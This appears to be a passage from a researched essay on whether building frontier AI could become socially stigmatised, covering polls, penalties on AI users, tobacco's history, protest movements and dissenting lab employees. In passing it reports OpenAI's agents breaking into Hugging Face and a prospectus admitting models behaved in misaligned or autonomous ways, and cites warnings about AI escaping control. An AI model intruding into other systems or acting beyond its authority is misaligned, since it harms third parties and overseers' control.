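Very few poll questions come close to measuring stigma, and the most common of these ask about trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29 per cent had "not so much". People are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In the CBS poll in May, 78 per cent thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share thought they wanted more power. But 71 per cent also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, which means many respondents must believe both good and bad things about them.

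People can distrust a profession without thinking it shameful to join. Americans have told pollsters for decades that they distrust members of Congress, but few parents would be ashamed if their daughter won a seat. Distrust also tends to fall on executives, whereas Miller's argument depends on people shunning ordinary engineers.

The public sometimes takes an AI company's side in a dispute. ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, commissioned a poll of 1,976 adults in February about a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Among those who had heard of it, 50 per cent called penalising the company government overreach, and 35 per cent called it necessary for national security. Some of those who called it overreach may just have disliked the government more than the company. But it is hard to imagine as many people defending a company that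 made nerve gas or cloned babies.

Favourability ratings are a little closer to stigma, since they measure how people feel about something rather than what they want done about it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 26 per cent had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, of the people and institutions on NBC's list, only Iran had a smaller share of positive views. The question was about AI itself, though, and people can dislike a product but still admire the skill of those who made it.

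In early 2025, Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* asked 1,000 adults to rate how moral AI is, from 1 ("extremely immoral") to 7 ("extremely moral"). About 39 per cent chose the midpoint, 36 per cent the immoral side and 25 per cent the moral side, and only 8 per cent chose "extremely immoral". By comparison, 86 per cent of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that cloning humans was morally wrong. The Verasight question is also ambiguous, because respondents might have been judging how chatbots behave, whether students should use them, or the people who build them.

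*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* looked for the refusal to weigh costs and benefits that is typical of a taboo. Across two studies of four uses of AI, most participants did not oppose using it, but most of those who opposed it said their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. This suggests that a minority of the public already treats some uses of AI as a moral matter. It cannot establish a taboo on building AI, because the questions were about using it and some opponents may only have doubted that it would ever prove beneficial.

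Other research suggests that most people weigh the benefits. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a study in which perceived benefits affected people's acceptance of an AI application more than perceived risks did. If that holds for frontier AI, a popular new medicine developed with AI could reduce opposition, which would not happen if the opposition were a real taboo.

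### How firm these opinions are

Small differences in wording can change poll results a great deal. In October, 57 per cent of ABC's respondents called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. When Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 52 per cent did, and 39 per cent said it did more harm. Many Americans could give both answers without changing their minds, because they see both harm and benefit and lean towards harm if a pollster makes them choose.

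Many respondents also know little about the subject. Rutgers asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they averaged 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Daily users scored 49 per cent, though 82 per cent of them thought they understood the basics. People can hold strong opinions about a technology they don't understand, and few who condemn cloning could explain nuclear transfer. But knowing little leaves people more open to persuasion by campaigners or companies.

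A poll about AI does not show how much people care about AI compared with rent or crime. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, and reports that 79 per cent worry the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI in their own words. Their most common worries were job loss, a lack of regulation, and fake or misleading information. Governments can respond to such worries with money or rules, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks building superintelligence is wicked.

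Most voters say they would put safety ahead of a race with other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The split in the Fox News poll was about eight in ten to two in ten. But neither question included the possibility of losing the race, which made safety easier to choose. The AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates caution, asked an earlier question in 2024. According to Time, 50 per cent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, and 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option made caution even easier to choose because it assumed that America could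 be cautious and also keep its rivals from building, which opponents of a slowdown doubt.

A survey about weapons provides a better test. In the summer of 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. One argument against it was that enemies who built the weapons anyway would gain an advantage. After considering both sides, 74 per cent favoured the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024, with almost no difference between the political parties, according to CISSM, the university's centre for security studies. So a large majority can support a ban on developing a technology even after hearing that a rival might cheat. However, a treaty would bind other countries too, and banning these weapons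 would not deprive people of help with homework or illness.

Opponents of AI may find the promise of cures harder to overcome. CBS found in September that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. But people are less enthusiastic about medical AI when it might treat them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found in a June survey of 3,488 adults that 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 per cent were comfortable. A new drug developed with AI but prescribed by a doctor in the usual way would probably win more support for AI than a machine that examines patients.

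People object to AI more in polls than in how they behave. About half of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) in March that they use AI for research, and half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, though a majority called it bad for society. Even heavy users were more often negative about AI (34 per cent) than positive (23 per cent) in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March. People may use AI and still sincerely want a rule that would bind everyone, themselves included, just as they drive cars while complaining about traffic. But few people are ashamed to drive, and these polls show no sign that people are ashamed to use AI.

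### A survey that would measure stigma

No published poll appears to have asked whether building superintelligence is morally wrong, or whether parents would mind if their child worked for an AI company. Both questions would be easy to ask. Gallup already asks Americans whether each practice on a list, including cloning, is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Adding "building AI that is smarter than humans" to that list would allow a direct comparison with cloning.

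A pollster could test for stigma by telling each respondent that their son or daughter has been offered a well-paid job, and asking how they would feel about telling their friends. The employer would be picked at random from a list including an AI company, a tobacco company, a weapons manufacturer, a bank and a hospital. The question has a precedent in the social distance scale, which the sociologist Emory Bogardus developed in the 1920s by asking people whether they would accept members of other groups as neighbours, colleagues or relatives by marriage. About 400 people per employer would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably. If people minded the AI company about as much as the tobacco company, its staff would bear a real stigma, whereas a response similar to that for the bank would mean that majority support for slowing AI development was an ordinary political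 opinion.

The survey should also find out whether moral objections depend on results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, offers a model. It measured whether people agreed that using autonomous weapons was "morally unacceptable", whatever the weapons' expected performance or effect on civilians. A pollster could ask people whether building superintelligence is morally unacceptable, then ask them again after telling them to assume it would be safe. This would separate people worried about danger from those who still objected, whose view might be closer to a taboo.

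To help predict whether condemnation could spread, pollsters could also ask people whether they would accept lower pay to avoid the job and what they think their friends would say about it. A list experiment, like those on chemical weapons, could show whether respondents were hiding admiration or disgust.

A national sample would still miss some of the people whose opinions matter most to AI researchers. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said the public should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI. He was not worried about facing that anger, because he lived in a bubble: "I won't meet those people." A survey of stigma would therefore need to include AI researchers' friends, partners, former classmates and colleagues, whose opinions would be much harder for them to avoid.

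## AI as a popular product and an admired career

Someone who takes a job at OpenAI can expect many of their friends to have used its products. People who worked on nerve gas or tried to clone a child had no such advantage. Frontier AI companies also pay extremely well, and AI researchers have won Nobel Prizes. A campaign to make building AI shameful would have to overcome this popularity, pay and prestige, although people who use AI already face some disapproval.

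### Users, customers and investors

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its release, and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). An OpenAI manager says in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that 200 million of them joined in two months. OpenAI supplied all these figures. More than 100 million customers now pay, or about one user in twelve, so most use it for free.

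The spread of chatbots does not seem to have made Americans less worried about AI. About half stayed more concerned than excited about it over roughly the same three years.

Businesses have become dependent too. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in all of 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

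In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that the company charged $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and that the price rose another 17 per cent on the first day. The prospectus listed 88 risks, the first of which was that Anthropic's models had behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and might do so again. Some buyers may have taken this for lawyers' caution, but it did not deter enough of them to harm the sale.

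AI is not yet profitable in the way cigarettes are. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, and many investors were nervous about how much the industry was spending. If they lost patience, AI companies would have less money whether or not there was any stigma against AI.

### Pay, prizes and official favour

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. Anthropic's seven founders each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the company's stock market debut, worth about $280 million at the final price. They have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which may make their fortunes look more respectable.

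Anthropic's revenue over the past year came to $6.6 million per employee. Paying an engineer an extra $100,000 a year to do work that others thought shameful would take 1.5 per cent of that sum. Most of the revenue goes on computing, but a wage premium like those in Swiss industries would still be a minor expense.

In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, which underlie today's AI. A day later, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The prizes honoured scientific work, not chatbots or attempts to build superintelligence. But Hassabis runs a company that does all three, and a young scientist who joins it can hope to work for a Nobel laureate. The honours can also help critics, and Hinton has used the attention to repeat his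 warning that AI could escape human control.

Rankings of preferred employers are weaker evidence of AI's prestige, because Google has been at or near the top of the research firm Universum's surveys of computing and engineering students since long before ChatGPT existed. Moves between companies may be more informative. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Anthropic had a stronger reputation for caution, and moving there may have eased some of these engineers' consciences while letting them continue their careers in AI.

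Governments add to AI's prestige. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, and that AI would now officially be called "Super Intelligence". Campaigners who want to make "superintelligence" a term of reproach now have to compete with a president who uses a version of it as a boast. China's government set a target in 2025 for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

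Merchant, a critic of the industry, thinks Trump's nationalist sales pitch is failing with the public. He also argues that warnings of extinction position OpenAI and Anthropic to make a great deal of money. This second argument has some merit. After 1945 the physicists who had built the atomic bomb became celebrities, even though the bomb horrified many people. A taboo on using nuclear weapons developed, but it didn't disgrace most of their designers. Fear of AI could likewise raise the standing of the engineers who understand it.

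### Why users are slow to condemn

People who condemn a tool they use every day have to give it up, explain why their own use is different, or feel like hypocrites. Many will find it easier not to condemn it. Users are also more lenient because people who disapprove of AI are less likely to start using it. A later version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that people one standard deviation higher in moral opposition to AI used it 42 per cent less, and it measured some people's opposition as much as 573 days before their use.

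Familiarity also makes a technology seem harmless. In a survey that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987, members of the American League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and X-rays as 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Both involve radiation, but people were used to X-rays from visits to the doctor. Someone who has often asked a chatbot for recipes without coming to harm may feel the same way about AI, although that experience is no evidence of how safe a far more powerful system would be. Campaigners can also take some hope from the survey, since it suggests that people can accept one form of a technology and dread another.

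Savers share in the industry's gains. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, could soon give many more Americans a stake through their retirement accounts (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

The sums savers could lose are probably too small to change many people's moral views. If someone had $100,000 in a fund that was 2 per cent Anthropic shares, and disgrace halved the price of those shares, the saver would lose $1,000, about as much as the fund might lose on a bad day. Employees who own shares have much more at stake, and so do governments that hope to tax the profits.

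It is also hard to condemn training a more powerful model without implicating the chatbot people like, because the same company makes both. Subscriptions to the current model help pay for the next one. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and it needs today's customers to help pay for them. The new model often replaces the old one under the same name, so ChatGPT's users may have welcomed several more powerful systems without thinking about it.

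Campaigners could accept today's chatbots and oppose only their successors, much as the public distinguished between cloning cells and cloning a child. But scientists who wanted stem cells did not need anyone to clone a baby, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its chatbot would expect to lose its customers to a rival.

### Disapproval of people who use AI

Some people are reluctant to admit using AI despite its popularity. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one respondent who wrote, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools." Another would tell people about using AI only after explaining how little it had done.

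*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments testing whether people think less of colleagues who use AI. The experiments involved more than 4,400 people, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace.

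They had reason to worry. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the employees who had used AI as lazier and less competent than either of the other groups, so the objection was not simply to getting help. In the third, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared for tasks suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

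Engineers can judge AI use just as harshly. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated that person 9 per cent less competent, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The average penalty was 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. Reviewers who had not adopted AI imposed a penalty of 0.46, while those who had adopted it imposed almost none (0.02).

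In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly 98 per cent of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label changed ratings by only 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, but engineers rated the same code lower when it was labelled as a junior author's. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they did not check whether every participant had noticed the AI label. But the result is consistent with the earlier study, which took place at a company where only 41 per cent of engineers had adopted AI. If adopters and non-adopters there kept their attitudes while adoption rose to 98 per cent, the average penalty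 would fall from about 0.28 to 0.03.

Others expect the stigma to last. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even for proofreading. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had people count emojis in five grids for a bonus of up to £1, and let some of them look up an AI system's correct answers. They then gave 491 other people in Britain 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying a counter's bonus, with each penny spent destroying five pence. On average, these people destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus when the counter had used AI on every grid, and about 10 per cent when the counter had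 no access to it. People who regularly used AI themselves increased their punishment less as the counter's AI use rose.

This experiment did not test a shortcut that didn't involve AI, such as copying a friend's answers, so participants may have resented the easy money more than the use of AI. The sums were also small, since destroying 36 pence cost a participant about seven pence.

The social penalty for using AI may last longer where people value personal effort or attention. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged others harshly for using AI on tasks that maintain relationships, but objected much less to its use for writing code or organising a schedule. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictional family doctors. They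 thought doctors who said they used AI were less warm and competent than those who said they never did, and they were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty was greater among younger people, so it may not fade as they replace older generations.

Penalties for using AI also tend to fall on people with less power, as stigma usually does. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that people associate AI with prestige and wealth, so an office worker who uses it may look efficient while a student who does looks like a cheat. By that reasoning, the engineers who build AI should face less stigma than the students who use it.

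### Art, writing and the people behind the models

Condemnation of AI-made art and writing is more public. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions for a time in 2023 because so many people were sending AI-written stories, and it still refuses them. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a video game that had sold millions of copies, because its developers had used generative AI.

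These objections do not always stop sales. In early 2025, more than 6,000 people signed a letter asking the auction house Christie's to cancel a sale of AI art. Christie's went ahead, and the sale raised about $729,000, more than Christie's had predicted.

Disapproval of AI art extends more easily to the people who build AI than disapproval of AI use at work does. The letter to Christie's criticized the model makers directly, accusing AI companies of exploiting artists by training models on their work without permission. An office worker who uses AI is usually accused of laziness, a charge that hardly fits an engineer who works late to improve a model. Niszczota and Grützner think people punish AI users because of what the use suggests about their character, not because they object to the technology. But these experiments measured opinions of users, so they don't show what the same people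 would think of the engineers.

The charge of exploitation has cost at least one AI company money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The next year it raised more than 50 times that amount from investors.

Public anger has also reached the heads of AI companies. Wilkins (2026), who shares the anger, complains in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* that they treat it as a failure of communication. He mocks a 6,500-word essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised abundance for everyone and expressed surprise that so many AI developers talked of doom. The essay shows that Zuckerberg is aware of the hostility, but he is evidently not ashamed of the work.

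### How long tobacco took

A popular and profitable product can become disgraceful, as tobacco did. In 1950 a British team and an American team each published strong evidence that smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer. Around half of American doctors smoked at the time, and Camels were advertised as the brand more doctors smoked than any other. By the early 1990s only about 3 per cent of American doctors smoked, and smoking had become embarrassing for a doctor.

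The law moved slowly:

| Year | Event | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Minnesota restricts smoking in most indoor public places | 25 |
| 1990 | The United States bans smoking on nearly all domestic flights | 40 |
| 2004 | Ireland bans smoking in workplaces, including pubs | 54 |
| 2007 | England bans smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places | 57 |
| 2025 | The Maldives bans tobacco for everyone born from 2007 onwards | 75 |

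Smoking also declined slowly. The share of American adults who smoked took 40 years to halve, from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 21 per cent in 2005, and another 18 years to fall to 11 per cent in 2023. Taxes, bans and medical advice all contributed, so stigma does not account for the whole decline.

Smokers could say the risk was their own business until the 1980s, when evidence mounted that their smoke harmed people nearby. Opponents of superintelligence already argue that it would endanger everyone, but because it does not exist, they cannot count deaths from it as doctors counted deaths from lung cancer.

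The tobacco companies also delayed the change by casting doubt on the evidence for decades, whereas some AI companies openly describe the dangers of their products. This openness should make it easier to persuade people that the danger is real, though it can also make those companies seem more trustworthy. AI has a further advantage over cigarettes because it helps people with their work. Many smokers wished they could stop, but there is little sign that most chatbot users feel the same.

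Stigma made smoking less common in rich countries, but it did not stop companies from making cigarettes or from inventing new products to sell to people who had quit. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.2 billion people still use tobacco, about as many as use ChatGPT each week. Philip Morris International took in almost $38 billion in 2024, and it now also sells nicotine pouches and heated tobacco.

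If AI followed tobacco's timetable, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the first state restrictions would come in 2047 and the first national ban like Ireland's in 2076. They could come sooner because news travels faster now than in 1950, or because of a disaster. But several AI companies hope to build superintelligence long before 2047.

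## Movements and dissenting employees

Tobacco took decades to lose its respectability, but many people who fear superintelligence think they have only years. Some march or lobby, some block office doors, and a few have resigned from AI companies. Most want governments to stop or slow the work, and very few say they want to disgrace the people who do it.

### What the campaigners want

PauseAI, a network founded in 2023, wants a pause in training the most powerful systems. Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, says in its *About Us* that it is not anti-AI and wants binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide what role AI should play. A Guardian report, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Pull the plug*, gives figures for both groups and for opponents of data centres in Scotland. The table lists them alongside other campaigns.

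| Campaign | Demand | Main tactics | Size or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause in training the most powerful AI | Marches, leaflets, lobbying | Groups in 17 countries |
| Pull The Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, interrupting industry events | About 300 members |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Blocking the doors of AI companies | One member went to jail in August 2026 |
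| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, and binding rules for powerful AI | Briefing legislators one at a time | More than 100 British parliamentarians in support by December 2025 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | A treaty to halt the race to superintelligence | Research, a popular book, a draft treaty | A bestseller in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | An open statement | More than 100,000 signatures |
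| Hollywood writers' union | Limits on how studios use AI | A strike | New contract terms in 2023 |
| Action to Protect Rural Scotland | Opposes data-centre plans | Freedom of information requests | Supporters' list grew from 400 to 4,000 |

StopAI, ControlAI and MIRI want something close to a taboo on building superintelligence, written into law. MIRI is a Californian research group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A treaty that MIRI researchers drafted that year would forbid using more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations to train a model, about a twentieth of the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The limit would be clear to an inspector with access to the records, but the public could not see when someone had exceeded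 it.

People with little else in common signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Such a broad group might keep a taboo from becoming one party's cause. But they gave up little by signing, and no company is known to have stopped work because of the statement.

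Unions and artists mostly want better terms. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released an almost silent album to protest against a British proposal to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Ministers later backed away from the proposal. Unions and artists have won more from AI companies and their customers than most campaigners have, but fair payment would satisfy many of them, and a company that paid them could still build superintelligence.

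Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition to data centres in the United States blocked projects worth $18 billion between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. The delayed projects may still be built, and a developer turned away by one county can apply in another.

Religious leaders could give a taboo moral authority. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. But Anthropic was invited to the Pope's presentation of his encyclical on AI, according to WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*. The Pope may have hoped to influence the company, but the invitation suggests he did not consider it disgraced.

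### A small coalition

PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together in London in February 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a success because two camps that had long been at odds, one worried about extinction and the other about present harms, turned out in equal numbers. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

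PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned. A PauseAI march in London in November again drew only "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. By comparison, about a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

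Members of the coalition agree on slowing AI down but disagree about what the problem is. Pull The Plug's invitation to a march on 5 December, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but does not mention superintelligence. At a protest over OpenAI's military work, one man told Platformer that he hated the power of rich people who are "not accountable" (*Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). He might accept a publicly owned superintelligence, which MIRI would strongly oppose.

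The campaigners have gained political allies. In 2023 *Go Mobilize* compared the first AI protests with those against genetically modified crops and judged that the AI protesters' lack of allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist.

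### Dissent inside the companies

Companies find it harder to disregard their own employees than protesters, because employees know the work. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 staff from all the major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, in late July 2026. The signatories did not have to give up their jobs or admit to doing anything shameful.

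Jacob Coxon had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By the next day his post had 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes, according to Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and polls taken that month showed little change in public opinion.

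*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. An Anthropic employee can apparently say this and keep working there, whereas in most industries someone who said it about the product would be expected to resign or face dismissal.

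In a November interview, Anthropic researcher Tao Lin said people "should be angry at me". According to Teslo, he had just told Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, that almost everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. He accepted responsibility but showed no sign of feeling disgraced.

The same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself and urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, did not say that Meta would slow down or that a government should require it to.

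Anthropic told investors in an October filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", CBS News reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, and says the core of the business plan is to have AI improve itself. An employee who calls the work dangerous is repeating what the company has already told its shareholders. The company's openness makes it less likely that one employee's condemnation will lead others to join in, because the first dissenter has no forbidden opinion to reveal.

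Employees have changed a company's conduct before. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but other contractors continued the work and Google dropped the promise in 2025. Maven was also a tiny part of Google's business, whereas frontier AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, but it had just learned that its agents had broken into another company, so the petition probably deserves little of the credit.

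### Are people refusing the jobs?

Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether more people have turned down jobs at AI companies, or left them on moral grounds, since Coxon resigned. According to Ghaffary, several safety staff left the major companies in the months before he did. Without a count for earlier years, this does not show that resignations have become more common.

Anthropic says in its filing that competition for staff is exceptionally intense. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports more than 600 vacancies and base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for some software engineers. The industry is growing faster than the supply of engineers, which is enough to explain these salaries, although employers also pay more for work that people think is shameful. Anthropic also reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if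 it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate wrote anonymously that they would not be happy.

Some people may have avoided working on AI in the first place. A reader of Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) thought many bright people would be making AI more capable if they did not believe it would end in extinction. That is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of people who never apply. A better test would be to compare how the share of job offers accepted at frontier AI companies changed after 8 September with the change at other technology companies. The companies have these figures but little reason to publish them.

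### Should campaigners shame individuals?

In his 2023 essay, Miller predicted a moral backlash without saying whether it would be good. He now wants one, directed at the people who lead, fund and staff the industry as well as at the technology.

Miller's best argument is that police and prosecutors would enforce a law against building superintelligence only if they believed it was righteous, because they would have to act against some of the richest people in the world. Stigma also needs no legislature, so it could begin at once. Miller adds that campaigners who say a company may kill everyone's children, but stay friends with its staff, give listeners a reason to doubt that they mean it. He thinks most people are already worried but don't know they are in the majority, so open condemnation would encourage others to speak.

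The point about sincerity is hard to answer. The enforcement point is less convincing, since officials enforce tax and building laws every day against people nobody considers evil. But few of those laws would close a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and Miller may be right that officials would need more conviction than usual to do that.

Critics reply that shaming people can make them more resistant to change. In one online discussion, participants brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, while debating whether AI developers were evil. A safety researcher at OpenAI answered that such comparisons did not make him want to engage with the people who held these views, although he said he took the risks seriously and was probably one of the easier employees to persuade.

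Shame may also drive careful people out of AI companies. Romero divides the people at these companies into those who are there because they fear what would happen without them and those who would rather do this work than anything else. If the worried ones leave, he expects the enthusiasts to speed up. This fits the laboratory experiments in which scrupulous workers avoided harmful jobs that others readily took. Miller replies that well-meaning people have worked inside these companies for years and the companies have raced ahead regardless. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan supports Miller, although nobody knows how much worse things would be if people like Hubinger had stayed away.

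Stigma could also end useful cooperation. Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If campaigners shunned everyone associated with the company, he would have to choose between the seat and his standing among people who share his fears. Relations are already deteriorating, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

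Timing also matters, because when a campaigner calls an engineer evil, onlookers have to decide whether the engineer is wicked or the campaigner is a fanatic. If few people already share the campaigner's view, most will decide the campaigner is a fanatic. Miller answers that polls already show widespread concern, though few of them asked about the engineers. A reader quoted in *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* warns that liberals could come to defend AI because Miller had described it to conservatives as a liberal project, even though he says he does not want it to become a partisan issue.

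### Condemning the act or the person

Some of Miller's critics are willing to tell engineers that their work is evil and might kill everyone, but not that they are evil people. The Talmud makes a similar distinction in the story of Rabbi Meir, who prayed for the death of some hooligans who tormented him until his wife Beruriah told him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Engineers can agree that their work is evil and leave, but it is much harder for them to agree that they are evil themselves. Calling them evil also does more damage if the campaigner turns out to be wrong.

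Research on crime gives this distinction some support. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1989 that shaming reduces crime when the community accepts the offender back, and tends to increase it when the offender becomes an outcast. In 2014 the psychologist June Tangney and colleagues reported on more than 400 people they had followed for a year after release from an American jail. Those who tended to feel guilty about what they had done were less likely to reoffend. A tendency to feel ashamed of oneself had mixed effects, partly because it led some people to blame others, and those people reoffended more. Engineers differ from these offenders because their work is legal and their friends admire it.

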